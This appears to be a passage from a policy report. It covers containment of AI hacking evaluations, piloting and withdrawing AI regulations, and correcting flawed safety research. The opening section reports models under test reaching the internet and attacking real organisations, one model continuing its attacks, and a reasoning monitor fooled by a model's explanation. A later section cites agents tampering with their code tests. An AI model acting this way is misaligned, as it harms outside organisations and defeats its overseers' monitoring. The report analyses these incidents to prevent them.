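1. Write down the scope. The instructions should name the systems that the model may attack and forbid it to touch anything else. Irregular's instructions gave the target's name and its address inside the test network, but according to Anthropic, they did not say what was out of bounds. A clear limit might well have stopped Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission. It might also have prevented some of the behaviour AISI saw, since nobody had told those models to leave real people alone. It would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment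 and security efforts* (2026) recommends giving limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the test, which may be false. Before each run, testers should also check that no real organisation uses the fictional names and that the model can solve the task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed.

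2. Have somebody else check the isolation. Before every evaluation, a person who did not build the test network should confirm that nothing in it can reach the internet. This would have caught all four of Anthropic's incidents and probably Meta's. It would not have caught AISI's, because the access there was intentional, and a routine check would have missed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's environment. To find such flaws, Anthropic now asks its partners to let the model look for weaknesses first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

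3. Watch the run as it happens. Anthropic's runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person reading the records the next day could not have recalled a package that was public for one hour. At AISI, general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, up to three days after the first unauthorised action. A monitor built for the test could have raised it sooner, and could have caught all the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents too.

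Irregular points out that monitoring is difficult because a hacking test is full of suspicious behaviour. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 141,000 runs, staff would have to examine about 1,400 false alarms to find six real ones. A simpler rule, ending the run on any contact with a machine outside the test network, would produce far fewer false alarms. The monitor should also not depend on the model's explanations. Anthropic tried out monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards, but these missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

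4. Agree on stop rules in advance. One rule should say what ends a single run, and another what ends every run of that kind. AISI's staff terminated all their runs within an hour of the alarm. At OpenAI, by contrast, a team had noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody passed on how serious it was, according to Casar's summary of the company's report. A written rule could have turned that observation into a halt weeks before the attack. The model needs a way to stop as well. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but the test did not let it.

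5. Name one person who is responsible across all the contractors. Anthropic and Irregular each could have checked the connection, and neither did. The person should work for the developer, which chooses the contractor and profits from releasing the model, and should sign a statement that the isolation check took place. This would have caught the same incidents as the second step, by making sure that somebody carried it out. Casar asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network records, and complained that its first reply did not answer. If a contractor finds a fault, the same person should make sure that its other customers hear about it that day.

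6. Notify the people harmed and pay for repairs. Notice cannot prevent an attack, but it can limit the damage, because an organisation that doesn't know about stolen credentials will not replace them. Anthropic took three days to tell the organisations once it had found the incidents. That delay was small beside the months in which nobody looked. AISI warned GitHub, the website its models had used, and worked with it to remove what they had left behind. In the OpenAI case, this step would have added little, since Hugging Face had already found the intrusion.

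Paying for repairs would also give the developer a financial reason to prevent harm. If each harmful run costs outsiders $200,000, six would cost $1.2 million, or about $8.50 for each of the 141,006 runs. It would then be worth spending up to $8.50 a run on precautions that prevent the harm. The developer should spend more if it takes the worst cases seriously, because a package that ran on 15 systems could have run on 15,000. It can set the money aside before testing begins, so that a small company harmed by a run does not have to sue for compensation.

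Records of harmless failures are useful too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Under that system, a run that reached the internet would expose the fault even if it harmed nobody.

### Realism and containment

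Too many precautions can make a test uninformative. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. If a sealed test makes a model look less capable than it is, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards.

This is a good argument for some internet access, but not for unlimited access. A model that needs to download common tools can use copies stored inside the test network, or reach a short list of approved sites. AISI is building finer controls of this kind and will require testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

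Testers can also run two separate tests, one without safeguards in a sealed network to measure the model's ability, and one with safeguards on a restricted connection to see how it behaves in realistic conditions. Anthropic says the safeguards on a model it sells would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. Casar objected that outsiders could not verify an earlier version of this claim while the company withheld the records, so a tester should confirm the claim before relying on it. Neither test shows what a model without safeguards could do with the whole internet available, but for the most capable models that gap may be worth accepting.

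Good test networks imitate real companies, so a model may also mistake a real company for part of the test. More convincing imitations make this mistake more likely unless the tester clearly states the test's limits.

### Suspending tests and starting again

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August, its internal tests were running again and it had let outside testers resume under new rules. It also suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). The effects of longer pauses in development depend on how rivals respond.

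Irregular usually has two or three days to complete an evaluation, so 39 days is a long interruption. It may put the public at risk if developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Suppose hacking tests would show that one in 20 new models needs stronger safeguards. If a developer releases two models while its tests are suspended, there is about a 10% chance that at least one needs stronger safeguards. To prevent this, a developer can promise not to release a model until it has passed the suspended tests.

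That promise puts the burden of the delay on the developer, but it also gives staff a reason to keep quiet about a fault that would trigger a halt. Short, narrow suspensions reduce that temptation. On the first day, though, nobody knows how far a fault extends, so it makes sense to stop every test that might share it. Once staff have found the cause, they can restart the tests it does not affect.

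Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs and releases until METR had finished its review. Anthropic had resumed outside testing while still planning that review. Waiting for METR would have added at least two months, which is hard to justify for a fault as simple as an open connection. Investigating why Mythos 5 kept attacking takes longer, but a sealed network protects outsiders in the meantime. A developer could therefore resume sealed tests once an outside reviewer has confirmed the isolation and the live monitor has caught a staged breach. Tests that need the internet should wait until the investigation of the model's behaviour is complete.

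## Piloting a measure, measuring its effects and withdrawing it

A measure that passes every check in advance can still do harm once it starts, and its sponsor will learn of the harm only if somebody has arranged to look for it. Take the rule that an outside laboratory must test every large AI model before release. The sponsor should settle five things in writing before it begins:

1. A baseline. Independent testers count the dangerous faults in models already on sale. They start before the legislature announces the rule.
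2. A comparison group, such as developers just below the size at which the rule applies.
3. Indicators of harm as well as success. Success would be fewer dangerous faults in released models. Signs of harm would include long delays, customers moving to developers outside the rule, and small developers closing.
4. A review date, such as two years after the start.
5. A result that would end the rule, such as a fall in faults of less than a fifth relative to the comparison group.

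Severe incidents are too rare to be the main indicator. In the earlier estimate, the rule lowered the yearly chance of a severe incident from 2% to 1.8%. The chance of seeing none in ten years would then be about 82% without the rule and 83% with it, so seeing none would be very weak evidence that the rule works.

### Separating a rule's effect from a general trend

Suppose a rule applies to large companies that sell AI agents but not to small ones. Officials count each company's harmful incidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

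| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the rule | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Other companies | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −3 |

If the large companies had followed the same trend as the others, they would have reached 18 incidents, so the rule seems to have prevented three per company. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. From the first row alone, the rule would appear to have backfired.

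This comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Officials can check whether their trends matched in several earlier years. If incidents at the large companies were already rising by two fewer a year than in the other group, the rule accounts for only one incident of the three-incident difference.

The comparison also works only if the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose that without the rule, incidents would have risen by four in both groups, to 16 at large companies and 14 at small ones. The rule drives some risky customers from large companies to less careful small ones, where they cause twice as many incidents. Large companies then have 15 incidents instead of 16, and small ones have 16 instead of 14. With equal numbers of companies in each group, the rule has increased the total, but the calculation in the table would still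 make it appear to have prevented three incidents per company. Officials therefore need to track where customers go.

If a rule makes companies look for incidents, the count may rise only because reporting has improved. An independent tester avoids this problem by examining the companies under the rule and the comparison group in the same way. It is harder to correct for a small number of companies, because one of them can shift the average. If a rule covers five developers, ten extra incidents at one of them raise the average by two per developer.

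### Pilots, sandboxes, phased starts and expiry dates

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: a few companies or places try the measure for a limited time | A mistake hurts few people, and everyone else can serve as a comparison group | Volunteers may be unusually careful, and companies may behave better while officials watch |
| Regulatory sandbox: companies try products under supervision and relaxed rules | Officials see a product's faults before it reaches the mass market | It tests products, not the rule that will later apply to them |
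| Phased start: the measure reaches different groups at different dates | Late starters serve as a comparison group, and everyone gets the protection eventually | Late starters have time to lobby for an exemption |
| Expiry date: the measure ends unless legislators renew it | Supporters have to make the case again, with evidence | Companies may wait for it to end, and a useful rule may lapse because legislators are busy |

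A phased start is probably the best choice for the testing rule if officials draw lots to decide which developers begin first. They can also add an expiry date, but this improves the decision about whether to renew the rule only if somebody has collected data on its effects by then.

In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox, for companies with new financial technology. Each company tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months, while a case officer helps it understand the rules. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied whether taking part helped companies raise money.

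Companies entered the sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could compare those already in it with those that would enter later. This is a good comparison because the FCA had judged both sets of companies promising, and their fundraising had followed similar trends beforehand. Companies raised about 15% more over the two years after entry. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of about 6%. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox companies and 158 similar ones that never entered, gave almost the same results.

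The 15% is harder to interpret than it looks, because it depends partly on the unit of money. Companies raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers had to add 1 to every amount before taking logarithms, and the effect of adding 1 depends on the unit. They report that other methods supported their conclusion.

None of these figures measures safety. A company that sold ruinous loans would count as a success if investors liked it. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox companies survived longer and patented more, but these are also benefits to companies. The researchers think investors treated admission as a sign of quality. If customers do the same, a sandbox could give them false confidence in an untested product. Officials who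 run an AI sandbox should therefore count complaints from the participating companies' customers and wrong decisions about them, and do the same for similar customers elsewhere.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a new law that took effect six days earlier delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

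The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards or other tools were available, and no later than the new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could again arrive before the standards are ready.

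EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups and Amnesty International, argues that legislators weakened safeguards before anyone had tested them, after intense lobbying by industry and the German government. It also warns that the delay encourages companies to sell systems before the new deadline. Under the law, a company that sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. The original Act already had a grace period of this kind, so the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it.

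The European Commission made no separate impact assessment for the changes. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) called them technical and said there were no options worth comparing, but the Commission could have compared different starting dates. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports the Commission's estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. A full comparison would also count the people whom faulty systems treat wrongly during the delay.

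The missing standards were a real problem, and the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing such problems. Their absence is evidence that the law was not ready to start, but not that its duties did harm, because no company had yet had to meet them. Unfinished preparation and commercial pressure explain the delay better than any measured effect. The law that delayed the duties also added a protection, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

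### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024. The law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027, so the first law never took effect.

The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act no longer requires developers and users of AI to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also drops compulsory impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the remaining rules mainly cover transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights when AI materially influences an important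 decision about them.

Supporters of the change argued that the first law was too broad, burdened local businesses and left them unsure how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). A more sceptical reading is that the state gave in to outside pressure. The developer xAI had challenged the law in court, and LawFuel, a legal news site, attributes the repeal partly to the Trump administration's campaign to override state AI laws. But pressure from Washington cannot be the whole explanation, because lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since 2024 and the replacement had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

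Colorado replaced its original law before it ever applied, so nobody could have measured any harm from it. Legislators acted on political and legal pressure and on forecasts of the law's costs, which nobody can now check, as with the forecasts for California's SB 1047. Colorado can still learn something from the replacement if, before January 2027, it records how often AI systems reject applicants for jobs and loans, and gathers the same figures from a neighbouring state.

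### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

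Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for narrowing its safety pledge: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet some of the stricter requirements alone. The thresholds were ambiguous for biological risk, for example. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

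In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi writes that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some now consider all developers' safety commitments worthless. TheZvi thinks blaming competition is an oversimplification, but not wrong. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

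Anthropic had more evidence than the legislators because its policy had been in force for over two years. By its own account, the policy had led it to build better safeguards at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy's thresholds proved ambiguous, but this did not require Anthropic to drop the pledge, since it had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The claim that it would be dangerous for Anthropic to pause alone is a forecast about rivals, and Anthropic profits if people believe it. Commercial and political conditions therefore seem to have influenced the decision to drop the pledge more than any harm the pledge had done.

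In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions to the policy by 8 July, so anyone who relies on such a policy has to keep checking which version applies.

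### Why some measures outlive their evidence

Other measures last long after the case for them has weakened. Suppose the testing rule turns out to be useless. Forty laboratories each earn €500,000 a year from it, and ten million customers cover the €20 million cost by each paying €2 more on their bills. Every laboratory has a strong reason to defend the rule, but hardly any customer will write to a legislator over €2. Developers that already comply may also defend it, since it burdens new competitors.

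There may also be no one responsible for examining a rule's results. Staff at the agency that enforces it would be investigating the value of their own jobs, and the legislator who sponsored it may have moved on to another bill. When the legislature passes the rule, it can set aside money for an evaluation by a body that does not enforce it.

The same imbalance can also get a useful rule dropped. If a few companies bear the cost of a safeguard and millions of people each gain a little from it, the companies are the ones who will organise. That fits the European case, where business groups asked for the delay. A review should therefore use the same standard of evidence for keeping a measure as for dropping it.

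### The cost of easy withdrawal

Companies also have less reason to comply with a measure that officials can easily drop. Suppose a company can spend $10 million to comply with a duty that starts in two years, or ignore it and pay a $15 million fine. Complying is cheaper if the duty is certain to start, but ignoring it is cheaper on average if the company thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that legislators will drop it. Repeated delays encourage companies to wait, and those that prepared early for August 2026 spent money that slower rivals could put off.

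Voluntary pledges have a similar problem. A rival may hold back if it trusts a developer's promise to pause, but not if the developer can cancel the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A pledge to pause only if named competitors did the same would commit the developer to less but would be easier to keep.

Withdrawing a measure should depend on conditions that its sponsor wrote in advance, not on convenience. The law can also require six months' notice before withdrawal. An emergency clause could immediately suspend a measure that is hurting people, but the suspension should end after a set period unless the evidence supports continuing it.

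### Correcting research and telling the people who used it

Researchers can stop people from relying on a mistake in a paper, even though they cannot repeal the paper. The imagined monitor described earlier caught 70 of every 100 cases in which an AI agent tampered with the tests for its code. Suppose another company reads the paper about the monitor and replaces its human reviewers with it. Two years later, the researchers find that the monitor catches only 45 of every 100 cases with newer agents. The company is now missing 55 of every 100 cases when it expects to miss 30.

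The researchers should first post a correction notice everywhere people find the paper, including the journal's page and the code's download page. In it, they should explain which result has changed, for which agents, and what users should do. In this case the original result was right for the older agents, so a dated warning is enough. If the original data were wrong, the researchers should ask the journal to retract the paper.

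Only people who look at the paper again will see a notice, and others may keep quoting a disputed number for years, as happened with the €31 billion estimate of the AI Act's cost. The researchers need to know who uses their work, and citations miss many users because companies often adopt a method without publishing anything. The researchers can invite users to register for safety notices when they download the code, and search developers' public safety reports twice a year. They should then write to each known user, starting with those who have removed another safeguard because of the paper.

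This work takes time, so the foundation that paid $400,000 for the monitor could hold back 5% of the grant ($20,000) for retesting and notices over the following three years. A corrected file is enough for small errors. If a correction might lead a user to restore a safeguard or withdraw a product, the researchers should contact that user the same day and ask for a reply.
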